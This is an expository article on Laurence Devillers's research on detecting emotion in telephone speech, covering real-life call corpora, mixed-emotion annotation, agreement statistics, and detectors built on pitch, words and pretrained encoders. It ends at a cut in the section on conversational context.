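# Laurence Devillers's research on detecting emotions in human speech

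## Recording emotion in real telephone calls

Laurence Devillers is a French computer scientist who studies how machines can detect emotion in human speech. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers*, she is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University and a researcher at LISN, a laboratory of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Her older papers use the laboratory's former name, LIMSI. She defended a thesis on speech recognition in 1992 and became an associate professor in 1995. According to Sorbonne University's *Laurence Devillers*, she then built dialogue systems, including some for the French railways, and turned to emotion in the voice in 2000. She began studying the ethics of such systems in 2016. In August 2020 the French National Research Agency (ANR) began funding her HUMAAINE chair, with 595,084 euros for 48 months. According to ANR's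 *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*, the chair aims to study social emotions in the voice and spoken "nudges", attempts by a machine to steer what its user does. Her main co-authors on telephone speech are Laurence Vidrascu and Ioana Vasilescu in the 2000s, Théo Deschamps-Berger in the 2020s, and Lori Lamel in both periods.

Work of this kind starts with a corpus, a collection of recordings with transcripts and labels. Annotators listen to the recordings and assign an emotion to each segment, which is a speaker's turn or part of one. Researchers then train a detector on some of the segments and test it on the rest. The detector can use the words, or it can use paralinguistic cues, which are everything else the voice conveys, such as pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses, breath and laughter. A transcript alone may not show the emotion, since "I have been waiting for ten minutes" can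 be information or a complaint. Listeners hear pitch rise when the fundamental frequency, or F0, increases. F0 is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (vibrations per second).

### Actors, simulated machines and real callers

In *Prosodic cues for emotion characterization in real-life spoken dialogs* (2003), Devillers and Vasilescu distinguish three kinds of emotional speech corpus, according to whether the speech comes from actors, people talking to a simulated machine, or real life.

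Recording actors gives researchers control over the speech they study. In RAVDESS, a collection described in *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), 24 professional actors speak the same two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotional states and at two levels of intensity. The spoken part contains 1,440 files. Because the words stay the same, any difference between an angry file and a sad one must lie in the voice. Researchers also know which emotion the actor intended and can record as many examples of each as they need. Devillers and Vasilescu accept that such material is the easiest to use, but they object that results on these archetypal emotions transfer poorly to real applications, where people also express emotion through their choice of words.

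In the second kind, called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants believe they are using a working machine while a hidden experimenter controls it. The experimenter arranges events that provoke real reactions. Véronique Aubergé gives an example in *Resources for the Processing of Affect in Interactions* (2006), a panel paper by Campbell, Devillers and colleagues. Her team chose people who badly wanted to improve their pronunciation in foreign languages and gave them what looked like software for doing so. Afterwards the participants labelled their own recordings, so each label came from the person who had felt the emotion, which isn't possible when annotators label strangers' telephone calls. The team collected 15 hours of recordings from 17 people and was surprised to find that most of the corpus was not speech.

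In the same panel paper, Devillers argues for the third source because it preserves the context of emotion. By "context" she means the events, inside or outside the body, that cause a person's emotional state. A stomach ache causes pain and the arrival of someone who helps causes relief, and the sufferer may feel both at once. An actor playing the sufferer experiences neither event. Devillers writes that this context is "rubbed out" in artificial data, which leaves emotional states simpler and more extreme than those people are actually in. She concludes that building a machine that recognises more than caricatures requires collecting speech from people whose emotions have real causes.

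Against acted speech this seems right to me­asure by, since the missing cause is exactly what acting replaces.

The argument is weaker against a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, where the frustration has a real cause even if the experimenter planned it. The case for real calls then rests more on the stakes and the number of speakers, because no laboratory can ethically frighten hundreds of people about their health. In *Real-life emotions detection* (2006), Devillers and Vidrascu still see a use for film actors in studying how to portray a recognisable emotion and in defining a scale of naturalness.

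*End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) describes two further advantages of telephone calls. The speakers do not notice the recording, so it cannot make them self-conscious. Callers can express emotion only with their voices, so no face or gesture can support or contradict what the annotators hear. However, the researcher gives up control over almost everything else, including the sound quality and how often each emotion occurs, and must protect the confidentiality of people who never volunteered for an experiment. A newer method, cited in *VoxEmo* (2026), is to retrieve emotional speech from existing podcasts.

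### The stock-exchange calls

The group's early work used calls to a stock-exchange customer service centre. The recordings existed for independent purposes, and the researchers obtained them through Amities, a European project on automated multilingual telephone services. In 2003 Devillers and Vasilescu described the corpus as 100 dialogues between 100 clients and 4 agents, about 5,000 speaker turns in all. Annotators heard an emotion in some 13% of it: 253 sentences of anger, 192 of fear, 167 of satisfaction and 51 of apology, against 4,295 neutral ones. (In 2006 Devillers and Vidrascu put the emotional share of their financial data at about 11%.)

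Most of this emotion is mild. Listeners who heard 40 of the sentences perceived the anger as irritation and the fear as anxiety. Callers to a financial service try to control what they show, and the two feelings often have the same source. Devillers reports in the panel paper that many clients sound annoyed when they are afraid of losing money. Although only 13% of the sentences are emotional, the client produced both neutral and negative speech in 76 of the 100 dialogues, so a typical call contains a few irritated or anxious sentences among many neutral ones.

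### The emergency calls

For stronger emotion, the group turned to calls to a medical emergency centre. *Detection of real-life emotions in call centers* (Vidrascu and Devillers, 2005) used 10 hours of these calls. By 2006 the corpus, called CEMO, had grown to 688 dialogues and about 20 hours, with 7 agents and 784 callers, 513 of them women. There are more callers than dialogues because two or three people often speak in one call. The transcripts contain 262,000 words, along with marks for breaths, silences, laughter, tears, throat-clearing and mouth noises. About a tenth of the speech has no transcript because too many people were talking at once.

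The centre gives medical advice day and night. The caller may be the patient or a relative, friend, colleague, neighbour or stranger. Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023), in *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations*, add that callers have regional and foreign accents, and that alcohol, medication or a cold alters some of the voices. All of this changes how a voice sounds for reasons unrelated to emotion.

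The agent follows a fixed strategy of finding out what the call is about and where the caller is, then getting enough detail to judge how urgent the case is. The agent may then send an ambulance, redirect the caller to a social or psychiatric centre, or tell the caller to go to hospital or ring a doctor. The caller wants to explain the pain or the fear. The group's intended application is a display that shows the agent the caller's emotional state during the call, to help the agent decide what to do.

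How much of CEMO is emotional depends on the paper. Devillers and Vidrascu gave 30% in 2006, and Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2023), in *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in an Emergency Call Center*, repeat that figure. The detailed counts vary much more:

| Year and source | What the count covers | Speakers | Segments | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Devillers and Vidrascu | Callers | 784 | 10,810 | 68% |
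| 2006, same paper | Agents | 7 | 11,207 | 89% |
| 2021, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues | Callers, four emotion classes only | 807 | 6,931 | 78% |
| 2023, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues | Callers | 870 | 17,679 | 41% |
| 2023, same paper | Agents | 7 | 16,523 | 61% |

In the 2006 count, the familiar 30% share of emotional speech fits only the callers; with agents included, the share is about 21%. In the 2023 count, well over half of the callers' segments carry an emotion, mostly fear. The 2006 paper also gives an average of 48 turns per dialogue, which implies about 33,000 turns. That is close to the 2023 total but about 50% more than the 2006 table of labels contains, so the table may cover only part of the material. Percentages from CEMO are hard to interpret without knowing their year and how the data were selected.

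### Recordings that nobody else can hear

The laboratory obtained the emergency recordings under an agreement with the AP-HP, the public hospital system of Paris. The agreement protects the callers' anonymity and personal information, and forbids the group to share the recordings or the labels. The panel paper describes the same restrictions for the financial calls. These restrictions seem reasonable, because a person who calls in a panic about a child's breathing has not agreed to let other laboratories study the recording, and a voice can identify its owner even after the name is removed.

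Restricted access to CEMO is still a considerable scientific drawback. Laboratories without access cannot listen to a segment and dispute its label, or run a rival detector on the same calls. Devillers (2013), in *Automatic detection of emotion from real-life data*, calls such data "tricky to distribute" and notes that many researchers saw acting as the solution to the shortage of it.

Devillers's group has made it possible for outsiders to check some of its methods, though not its results on the emergency calls. *Real-life emotion-related states detection in call centers* (Devillers, Vaudable and Chastagnol, 2010) compared the emergency calls with calls about service complaints, and measured the voices with openEAR, a tool available to other researchers, instead of the group's own software. In 2021, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues tried their detector on a corpus that other laboratories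 can obtain before trying it on CEMO, the corpus of emergency calls.

The *Simsamu dataset* on Hugging Face avoids the problem by using simulated French medical dispatch calls. Trainee emergency doctors took turns playing the caller and the doctor, and the dataset's licence lets anyone reuse it. But because the calls were a training exercise, none of the callers were actually ill.

### Real callers beside ten actors

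The public corpus in the 2021 experiment was IEMOCAP, which the University of Southern California made with ten professional actors, five women and five men. They performed dialogues in pairs, some scripted and some improvised. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues used only the improvised dialogues, which should be closer to natural talk, and compared them with the 6,931 caller segments from CEMO.

IEMOCAP has fewer speakers than CEMO but much more speech from each. The paper reports an average of 236 segments for each of IEMOCAP's 10 speakers and 13 for each of CEMO's 807 callers, though its totals work out to somewhat lower averages of 228 and between 8 and 9. Segments are also longer in IEMOCAP, averaging 4.4 seconds from the actors and 1.7 from CEMO's callers. That amounts to about 17 minutes of speech from each actor and at most 22 seconds from each caller.

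People's ordinary voices differ, so a fast, high voice may be a sign of fear in one caller and normal in another. The obvious way to tell is to compare the caller's voice with the same caller's voice in a calmer moment. Such comparisons are possible for every IEMOCAP actor, since each expresses all four emotions in the experiment, but only 4% of the CEMO callers express all four emotions used for that dataset. Annotators heard only neutral speech from 322 of the 807 CEMO callers.

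For one of the 2023 experiments, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues wanted 1,056 segments each of anger, fear, neutral and positive speech. There were too few angry segments from callers, so the researchers added annoyed and impatient segments from the agents. As a result, the anger class has 149 speakers, compared with 544 in the positive class, and some of its examples come from a small number of agents. In its other 2023 paper, the group acknowledges a possible bias.

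The comparison does not isolate the effect of acting, because the corpora differ in other ways. IEMOCAP is in American English and CEMO is in French. CEMO's telephone recordings have half the sampling rate, so they lose the higher frequencies. The four emotions also differ, with sadness and happiness in IEMOCAP where CEMO has fear and a broad positive class. Recording several hundred actors over poor telephone lines would reproduce much of the variety in CEMO, but not the causes of emotion that Devillers cares about. However, evidence from another setting suggests that the contrast between acted and real-life recordings is general. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) reports on consultations recorded by a microphone on the clinician's lapel, where the speech was also spontaneous, the emotions subtle, the room noisy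 and most of the talk neutral.

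## Labelling mixed and uncertain emotions

Before annotators can label a telephone call, researchers must decide what kind of description to ask them for.

### Names, scales and causes

Researchers most often label an emotion with a named category, such as anger or fear. They can also rate the speaker on continuous dimensions, usually activation (how aroused the speaker is) and evaluation (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is), which many papers call arousal and valence. They can also describe how the speaker appraises events, for example whether the cause of the emotion was new or welcome.

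Vidrascu and Devillers (2005), in *Annotation and Detection of Blended Emotions in Real Human-Human Dialogs*, explain why they chose categories. Only the speaker can reliably report an appraisal, and the annotators of a recorded call cannot ask the speaker. Activation and evaluation do not separate fear from anger, because both emotions are unpleasant and both can be highly activated. A third dimension, control, could in principle separate them, since angry people usually feel more able to act than frightened people do.

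Categories also have a drawback, because researchers must choose a short list in advance and annotators cannot record an emotion that is missing from it. The three descriptions are compatible, and *Real life emotions in French and English TV video clips* (Devillers, Cowie and colleagues, 2006) combines them in one scheme for television interviews. The group's detectors for the telephone calls use the categories.

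### The emotion a listener can hear

Vidrascu and Devillers chose to have annotators label what the caller expresses rather than what the caller feels, because asking them to work out a stranger's inner state invites guesses that nobody can check. Under this rule, annotators should label a caller who hides panic behind a steady voice as Neutral. The rule does not settle how far expression reveals feeling.

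Even "expressed" is ambiguous, since what a speaker tries to convey can differ from what listeners hear. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, using an Italian corpus in which 431 people performed seven emotional states and five listeners judged each clip. Individual judgements matched the intended emotion 66% of the time. The most frequent answer among the five listeners matched it for 79% of all clips but only 67% of fear clips, which listeners often confused with sadness. Nobody instructed the emergency callers in CEMO to sound afraid, so their recordings allow no such comparison, and a Fear label there means that an annotator heard fear.

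### From one label to two

For the stock-exchange calls, the group began with five labels: Anger, Fear, Satisfaction, Excuse (an apology) and Neutral. Two annotators listened to the 100 dialogues independently and gave each sentence one label. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A third listener settled the ambiguous cases, most of which were sentences that might not have been emotional. These cases made up 2.7% of the corpus, but 19% of the sentences with an emotion label.

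Although annotators had agreed closely on the labels, detectors trained on them confused anger with fear, and Vidrascu and Devillers suspected that many turns contained both. They took 50 emotion names from HUMAINE, a European research network on emotion, and asked five people which ones were relevant to call centres. A majority vote reduced the list to 20. Annotators could now give a segment a major label for the dominant emotion and, if they heard another, a minor label. Two new expert annotators relabelled the turns previously marked Anger or Fear this way, this time hearing them in context. They chose the same major label in 64% of cases and had no label in common in 13%.

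To combine the two opinions, the researchers computed an emotion vector, a list of weights with one entry per emotion. A major label counts 2 and a minor label 1, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. In the paper's example, both annotators choose Anger as the major label. One adds Fear as the minor label and the other adds Other Negative. The total is 6, so the vector is:

- Anger: (2 + 2)/6 = 4/6
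- Fear: 1/6
- Other Negative: 1/6

Keeping only the major labels would have left Anger as the only emotion. The weights of 2 for a major label and 1 for a minor label are a convention, and weights of 3 and 1 would have raised Anger's share to 6/8.

Vidrascu and Devillers counted a turn as a mixture if Anger and Fear both had a weight above zero, which made 40% of the relabelled turns mixtures. They attributed the mixtures to the clients' fear of losing money. In 78% of turns, the originally labelled emotion still weighed at least as much as the other, so the old labels had usually recorded the stronger emotion and left out any weaker one.

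The 40% of turns that the rule counts as mixtures includes some on which the annotators simply disagreed. If one person hears only anger and the other only fear, each emotion gets 2 points out of 4. If both people hear both emotions but differ on which dominates, each emotion gets 3 points out of 6. The vector is half anger and half fear in either case. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes more generally that vote shares preserve how often annotators chose each label but lose which labels occurred together. Here, though, the annotators had no label in common in only 13% of turns, so complete disagreement can account for at most a third of the mixtures. In most of the other mixtures, at least one annotator must have heard both emotions.

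### Labels for the emergency calls

The group used major and minor labels for CEMO as well, and arranged the labels in two levels. Annotators choose a fine label, and researchers can later merge the fine labels into macro-classes. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues listed them as follows in 2021:

| Macro-class | Fine labels |
|---|---|
| Fear | Fear, anxiety, stress, panic, embarrassment, dismay |
| Anger | Annoyance, impatience, hot anger, cold anger |
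| Sadness | Sadness, disappointment, despair, resignation |
| Positive | Relief, interest, compassion, amusement |
| Pain | Pain |
| Surprise | Surprise |
| Neutral | Neutral |

In 2006 there were eight macro-classes, because Relief was separate from the other positive emotions. Merging labels into macro-classes helps when two annotators disagree about whether a voice is anxious or stressed, since both answers count as Fear. It also helps with rare emotions: in Devillers and Vidrascu's 2006 count, the fifteen rarest labels together accounted for 4.5% of callers' segments, compared with 17.7% for anxiety.

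The typical mixtures differ from those in the financial calls. Devillers reports in the panel paper by Campbell and colleagues that callers most often combine relief with anxiety, usually near the end of the call, when they know help is coming but still fear for their health. She suggests that listeners can perceive both because the words and context convey one emotion and the voice conveys the other. Agents sound both impatient and anxious when a case is urgent and they struggle to communicate with the caller.

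Such mixtures are fairly rare in the later counts. In the 2023 table by Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, the three most frequent caller mixtures combine fear with a positive emotion, sadness or pain, and together cover 374 of 17,679 segments. Mixtures make up at most about 9% of the callers' emotional segments, even counting every segment outside the table's single-emotion classes as a mixture. Anger with fear, the combination that led to the two-label scheme, is not among the top three. The 40% figure therefore applies to turns in financial calls that annotators had already marked as angry or fearful.

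Devillers and Vidrascu check whether each annotator is consistent, since two people can hear the same voice differently and not every disagreement is a mistake. Annotators relabelled small sets of dialogues at intervals, for instance once a month, and gave about 85% of the utterances the same labels as before. This is a raw percentage, so the many easy Neutral segments probably raise it.

The group also ran a perception test in which listeners heard mixed emotions, including positive with negative, in part of the corpus. Abrilian, Devillers and Martin (2006), in *Annotation of Emotions in Real-Life Video Interviews*, obtained a similar result from 40 people who labelled television clips. These tests make it unlikely that the mixtures only reflect how two particular annotators labelled the calls, but they cannot establish that the callers felt both emotions.

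### Why agreement on agents is low

Kappa corrects the observed agreement between annotators for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa values for CEMO's callers are 0.57 in 2006, 0.61 in 2021 and 0.54 in 2023. For agents, kappa is 0.35 in all three years. In 2021 the group also tried a more lenient rule that accepted any shared label, major or minor, but this raised kappa only to 0.65 for callers and 0.37 for agents. One likely reason is that most confusions are between Neutral and some emotion, as Devillers and Vidrascu found, and an annotator who hears no emotion has little use for a minor label.

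Part of the low score for agents may come from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two classes, neutral and emotional, and that each annotator calls 89.2% of agents' segments neutral, the share in the 2006 count. By chance, both would choose "neutral" for 79.6% of segments and "emotional" for 1.2%, for a total of 80.7% after rounding. If they agree on 87.5% of segments, kappa is (0.875 − 0.807)/(1 − 0.807), or 0.35.

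For callers, 67.6% of segments were neutral and kappa was 0.57, so the same two-class calculation gives a raw agreement of about 81%. Annotators could therefore agree more often about agents than about callers and still get a much lower kappa for agents.

Deschamps-Berger and colleagues suggest instead that agents regulate their emotions and produce subtle expressions that are hard to label consistently. Their 2023 count fits this explanation better, because only 61% of the agents' segments in it are neutral. With that share, a kappa of 0.35 would mean a raw agreement of about 69%, so the low kappa would reflect a lot of real disagreement. The two counts differ too much to show how far each explanation applies.

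### Continuous ratings of customer-service calls

The group chose dimensions after all for a later corpus, CusEmo. In *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng and Devillers (2023) argue that emotions in such calls are subtle, change continuously and often match none of the basic categories. They started with 5,548 conversations, about 375 hours, from a French call centre for business travel. They kept only the French-language calls, used software to separate the client's speech from the agent's, and ranked the recordings by how much the pitch (F0) varied, assuming that more variation signals more emotion. This selection makes good use of the annotators' time, but CusEmo cannot be used to estimate how common emotion is in ordinary calls.

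Two psychology students listened to the recordings and moved a joystick as the emotion changed. The horizontal axis represented pleasantness and the vertical axis activation, each from −1,000 to 1,000, and the software stored the position twice a second. Feng and Devillers left out a third scale for dominance, or control, because annotators find it hard to identify consistently and to rate along with the other two. The students rated clients in 469 conversations, totalling 13.15 hours, and agents in 88.

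Agreement varied widely between conversations. Feng and Devillers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly. For clients, the correlation averaged 0.62 on pleasantness and 0.52 on activation, but in individual conversations the correlation on pleasantness ranged from −0.27 to 0.97. Agents were still not easy to annotate when rated on a scale instead of by naming their emotions, and their average on pleasantness was only 0.29.

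The researchers then trained a neural network to reproduce the average of the two students' ratings. They scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical curves and falls when the predictions have the wrong shape or level. The network reached 0.667 for pleasantness and 0.499 for activation. When they also trained it to predict how empathetic the client was, its pleasantness score rose to 0.699. Feng and Devillers tried several weights for this extra task and highlighted the best result, so the true benefit may be smaller.

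A more serious limitation is that they used only 215 of the 469 client recordings, those with agreement above 0.7 on pleasantness. The scores therefore don't cover the clients whose emotions were hardest to judge.

The objection from 2005 also still applies, because impatience and worry, two of the most frequent emotions in these calls, are both unpleasant and can be equally activated. Categories seem the better choice for CEMO, since an emergency agent has more reason than a supervisor monitoring service quality to care whether a shouting caller is angry or terrified. The supervisor may only need to know that a client is upset.

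### Two experts or many listeners

All of these corpora rely mainly on two annotators. For the stock-exchange calls, Vidrascu and Devillers chose two experts over a majority vote among three or more untrained people. Experts can learn a long list of labels and explain their decisions. In the panel paper, though, Devillers accepts that a vote among at least three annotators gives less subjective labels, but says these are difficult to obtain for a large corpus. Véronique Aubergé adds in the same paper that experts detect emotion with the same ordinary human ability as everyone else. With only two annotators, it is also hard to separate personal habits from real ambiguity. Abrilian and colleagues found differences between male and female coders, which a pair could not have revealed.

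Using more listeners creates other problems. Chou, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) note in *Minority Views Matter* that crowdsourcing is fast and cheap but lowers label quality, and that some disagreement comes from people who have little interest in answering correctly. Training does not remove disagreement. For *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), experts rated 12,600 audio files using 40 emotion categories, and their agreement was low. The developers attribute this to the complexity of perceiving fine-grained emotions. They may be right, but careless annotation would also produce low agreement. Devillers's relabelling test would help distinguish the two explanations, since careless annotators should contradict their own earlier labels as well as each other's.

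How researchers handle disagreement between labellers matters as much as how many labellers they hire. Researchers often keep only segments where one emotion gets more than half of the votes. Chou and colleagues calculated that this rule discards 31% of IEMOCAP and 48% of a large podcast corpus, which makes tests easier than real use, where a detector must handle every segment. They propose keeping all segments and using the distribution of votes as the correct answer. In their experiments, detectors trained on all the data performed better overall, even on tests restricted to segments with a clear winner.

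In 2006 Devillers described using the emotion vector effectively in machine learning as a future objective, and her experiments with Vidrascu that year used only segments without mixtures. Omidi and Hansen trained networks on almost the same representation in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). At least five annotators labelled each of the 267,905 utterances in their podcast corpus, giving a primary emotion and optional secondary ones. In one version, the training target is a weighted average of the distributions of primary votes (90%) and secondary votes (10%).

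Training on the distribution of listeners' votes instead of the single winning label brought the predictions much closer to those votes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.322 to 0.189 on the main test set. The networks' ability to name the winning emotion barely changed, and on the most ambiguous utterances the best network trained on vote distributions only tied with the best one trained on single labels. Giordano and colleagues likewise found better probabilities but no real improvement in the final choice of emotion.

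Better probabilities could still help an emergency agent, because a display could show "probably fear, possibly anger" instead of naming one emotion as if it were certain. CEMO is poorly suited to training such a system because two annotators give only a coarse estimate of how a larger group of listeners would divide. Giordano and colleagues caution that even five votes do not show that division exactly.

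## Detecting emotion from the voice and the words

Once the speech is labeled, researchers can look for measurable differences between, for example, fearful and neutral speech, and build a detector that uses them. Devillers's group started with pitch.

### Pitch in the stock-exchange calls

Devillers and Vasilescu had asked listeners to describe the melody, speed and loudness of the 40 test sentences, as well as name the emotion in each. Most heard a flat melody in neutral sentences and apologies, and a varying one in the rest. Loudness showed no consistent pattern. In 2003 the researchers therefore measured pitch (F0) across the whole stock-exchange corpus with the speech analysis program Praat.

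F0 exists only while the vocal folds vibrate, as they do for vowels but not for "s" or "t", so each sentence gives a series of voiced stretches separated by gaps. The mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of F0 had little relation to emotion. Two other measurements worked better. One was the F0 range, which is the highest value in a sentence minus the lowest. The other was the largest change in F0 between two consecutive voiced stretches, which can capture a sudden change in the voice.

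| Label | Mean F0 range (Hz) | Mean largest jump (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 228 | 127 |
| Anger | 220 | 129 |
| Excuse (apology) | 201 | 97 |
| Satisfaction | 174 | 91 |
| Neutral | 171 | 81 |

Angry and fearful speech differ clearly in pitch from neutral speech but hardly at all from each other. On these averages, pitch can help show that a client is upset but not whether the client is angry or afraid.

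The averages also mix many different voices, so Devillers and Vasilescu repeated the comparison within each of the 76 dialogues where the client produced both negative and neutral speech. In 46 of them (61%), both measurements were higher for anger and fear than for neutral speech. The pattern held for 75% of speakers for anger alone and 68% for fear alone. However, both measurements, the range and the largest jump, tend to grow with sentence length because longer sentences have more chances for an extreme value. The researchers did not correct for this, so if upset clients speak in longer sentences, that accounts for part of the difference.

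Two clients show how much people vary. A woman's F0 range averaged 340 Hz in her fearful sentences and 190 Hz in her neutral ones, which fits the general pattern. A man's range rose from 206 Hz when neutral to 292 Hz when angry, but fell to 73 Hz when he was afraid, so a detector that treats a wide pitch range as a sign of fear would miss his. He produced only two fearful sentences, so that figure is rough, but the annotators had clearly heard fear in them. Devillers and Vasilescu suggest that he expressed it by other means, and note that fear often comes with repetitions and hesitations.

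### A hundred measurements and a classifier

To improve detection, Vidrascu and Devillers measured more features of speech. In 2005 they added loudness, speaking rate, silences and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). By 2006 they were using about a hundred measurements, including jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in the timing and strength of the vocal folds' vibration), breathing in and out, laughter and crying. They expressed pitch relative to each speaker's voice. Transcribers marked the breaths, laughter and crying by hand, so the 2006 detector was not fully automatic.

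Each segment becomes a row of numbers. A classifier is an algorithm that learns a rule for separating rows with different labels, then applies it to new segments. One widely used kind, the support vector machine, treats each row as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates points with different labels.

Vidrascu and Devillers compared four classifiers on the stock-exchange calls. The best version of each correctly separated negative from neutral turns 71% to 73% of the time, so the choice of algorithm mattered little. Using more measurements could lower accuracy. A decision tree, which sorts turns through a series of yes-or-no tests, scored 73.0% with the ten best measurements and 69.4% with all of them.

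The detector was much worse at telling anger from fear. It was right 56% of the time, or about 60% when it also used pauses and fillers such as the French "euh". The meaning of these percentages depends on how many turns of each kind the test contained. In the whole corpus, always answering "neutral" would have separated neutral from negative sentences correctly about 91% of the time, so the 73% is only impressive if Vidrascu and Devillers tested similar numbers of each, as they presumably did. If the numbers of angry and fearful turns were also equal, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 56% is barely better.

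Human listeners had distinguished the two emotions with 75% accuracy in an earlier test on the same corpus. The recordings therefore contained information that the detector was not using, though the listeners could also understand the words.

### How to score a detector

In a 2006 experiment on CEMO, Devillers and Vidrascu tested separate emotion detectors for words and voice. They used callers' turns labelled as anger, fear, relief or sadness, and left out neutral and mixed turns. They trained both detectors on 1,618 turns from 501 speakers and tested them on 640 turns from 179 other speakers.

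The word detector ignores word order and asks whether each word is more common with a given emotion than in the calls generally. For an utterance *u* of *L* words, the score for emotion *E* is:

score(*u*, *E*) = (1/*L*) × sum over the words *w* of log[(λP(*w*|*E*) + (1 − λ)P(*w*)) / P(*w*)]

Here P(*w*|*E*) is the word's frequency in training turns with emotion *E*, and P(*w*) is its frequency in all training turns. The detector chooses the emotion with the highest score. Suppose "thanks" makes up 4% of the words in relieved turns and 1% of all words. With λ at 0.75, the value the researchers preferred, the ratio is (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1)/1 = 3.25. Its natural logarithm, about 1.2, raises the score for Relief. A word that never occurs in the relieved turns has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the score by about 1.4. Without the general frequency in the formula, a single unseen word would make the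 score minus infinity, a serious problem with only 160 relieved turns to learn from.

Devillers and Vidrascu also reduced words to their stems, so that different forms of a verb counted as one word. This cut the vocabulary from 2,856 forms to 1,305 and raised the share of correct answers from 67% to 78%.

The voice detector was right 60% of the time, but a program that always answered "Fear" would have done as well, because 384 of the 640 test turns were fearful. Class-averaged recall distinguishes the two because it gives each emotion equal weight, however rare. It is the share of each emotion's segments that the detector finds, averaged over the emotions.

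| Emotion | Test turns | Words | Voice | Always "Fear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 49 | 59% | 39% | 0% |
| Fear | 384 | 90% | 64% | 100% |
| Relief | 107 | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| Sadness | 100 | 34% | 57% | 0% |
| All turns correct | 640 | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| Class-averaged recall | | 67% | 54.5% | 25% |

The "Always Fear" column and the 54.5% are calculated from the counts and recalls that Devillers and Vidrascu give, but they did not publish this comparison. The voice detector's 54.5% is more than twice the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent.

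The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Raising λ to 0.85 increased the word detector's overall score from 78.0% to 80.3% but lowered its class-averaged recall from 67.2% to 64.6%. Choosing λ by the overall score alone would therefore have favored the detector that was worse, on average, across the four emotions. (The researchers compared values of λ on the test turns, which slightly inflates the published scores.) Class-averaged recall also has a drawback, because just 49 angry turns determine a quarter of the score. Detecting five more of them would have raised it by about 2.6 points.

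The word and voice detectors made different mistakes. Relief was easy to detect from words because callers say things like "thanks" and "I agree". Sadness was much easier to detect from the voice, but the voice detector misclassified 37% of the angry turns as fear. Devillers and Vidrascu concluded that combining the two detectors should improve the results.

### Pretrained encoders

By the 2020s researchers no longer had to choose the measurements themselves. A pretrained encoder is a neural network that has learned regularities in speech or text from large amounts of unlabelled material, so it needs far fewer labelled examples for a particular task. For CEMO, *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2023) used a version of the speech encoder wav2vec2 trained on 3,000 hours of French, including some telephone conversations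 and emotional speech. Its text encoder, FlauBERT, was trained on 71 gigabytes of French text.

They added a small classifier to each encoder and trained it, along with the encoder's later layers, on their balanced set of 4,224 segments. The earliest layers stayed fixed. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, always with speakers absent from the training data.

The simplest way to combine the encoders is to let each give a probability for every emotion and average the two. Cross-attention combines them earlier, while wav2vec2's output is still a list of vectors, one for each brief slice of sound, and FlauBERT's is a list of vectors for words or parts of words. After roughly aligning the lists, the network applies this formula:

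Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) × *V*

In one direction, *Q* comes from the text, and *K* and *V* come from the speech. The network compares each text vector with all the speech vectors, then divides the results by √*d* to keep them from becoming too large, where *d* is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output for each piece of text is then an average of the speech vectors that gives the most relevant sounds the most weight. The best system also did this in the other direction, from speech to text, and averaged the two outputs.

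These are the results for the larger versions of the encoders, with recall for each emotion and the class average in per cent:

| Detector | Anger | Fear | Neutral | Positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 61.0 | 60.7 | 73.2 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Voice | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Both, averaging the probabilities | 79.7 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| Both, with cross-attention | 82.4 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 87.9 | 79.4 |

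Combining voice and words clearly helps, as the 2006 errors had suggested. Cross-attention beats simple averaging by only 0.4 points, or about 17 of 4,224 segments, which is too few to show that the more complicated method is better. Most of the gain from combining is in anger, the class to which the researchers had added agents' speech. Recall for fear rises by less than two points over the voice detector alone, and the best system still misses more than a quarter of the fearful segments.

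Deschamps-Berger and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the audio in CEMO carries more emotional information than the text. That is true of the recordings as a whole, but they contain words as well as tone, and the researchers acknowledge that wav2vec2 picks up some of those words. The results therefore don't show that tone matters more than words. The text detector also worked from manual transcripts. During a real call it would have to rely on automatic speech recognition, which makes mistakes, especially with distressed speakers on a poor line, so the same systems would probably score below the reported 70% and 79%.

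### Adding the rest of the conversation

Many segments are too short to interpret alone. Those in the balanced set average 2.3 seconds and about eight words. In their other 2023 paper, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues also gave the detectors some of the surrounding conversation.

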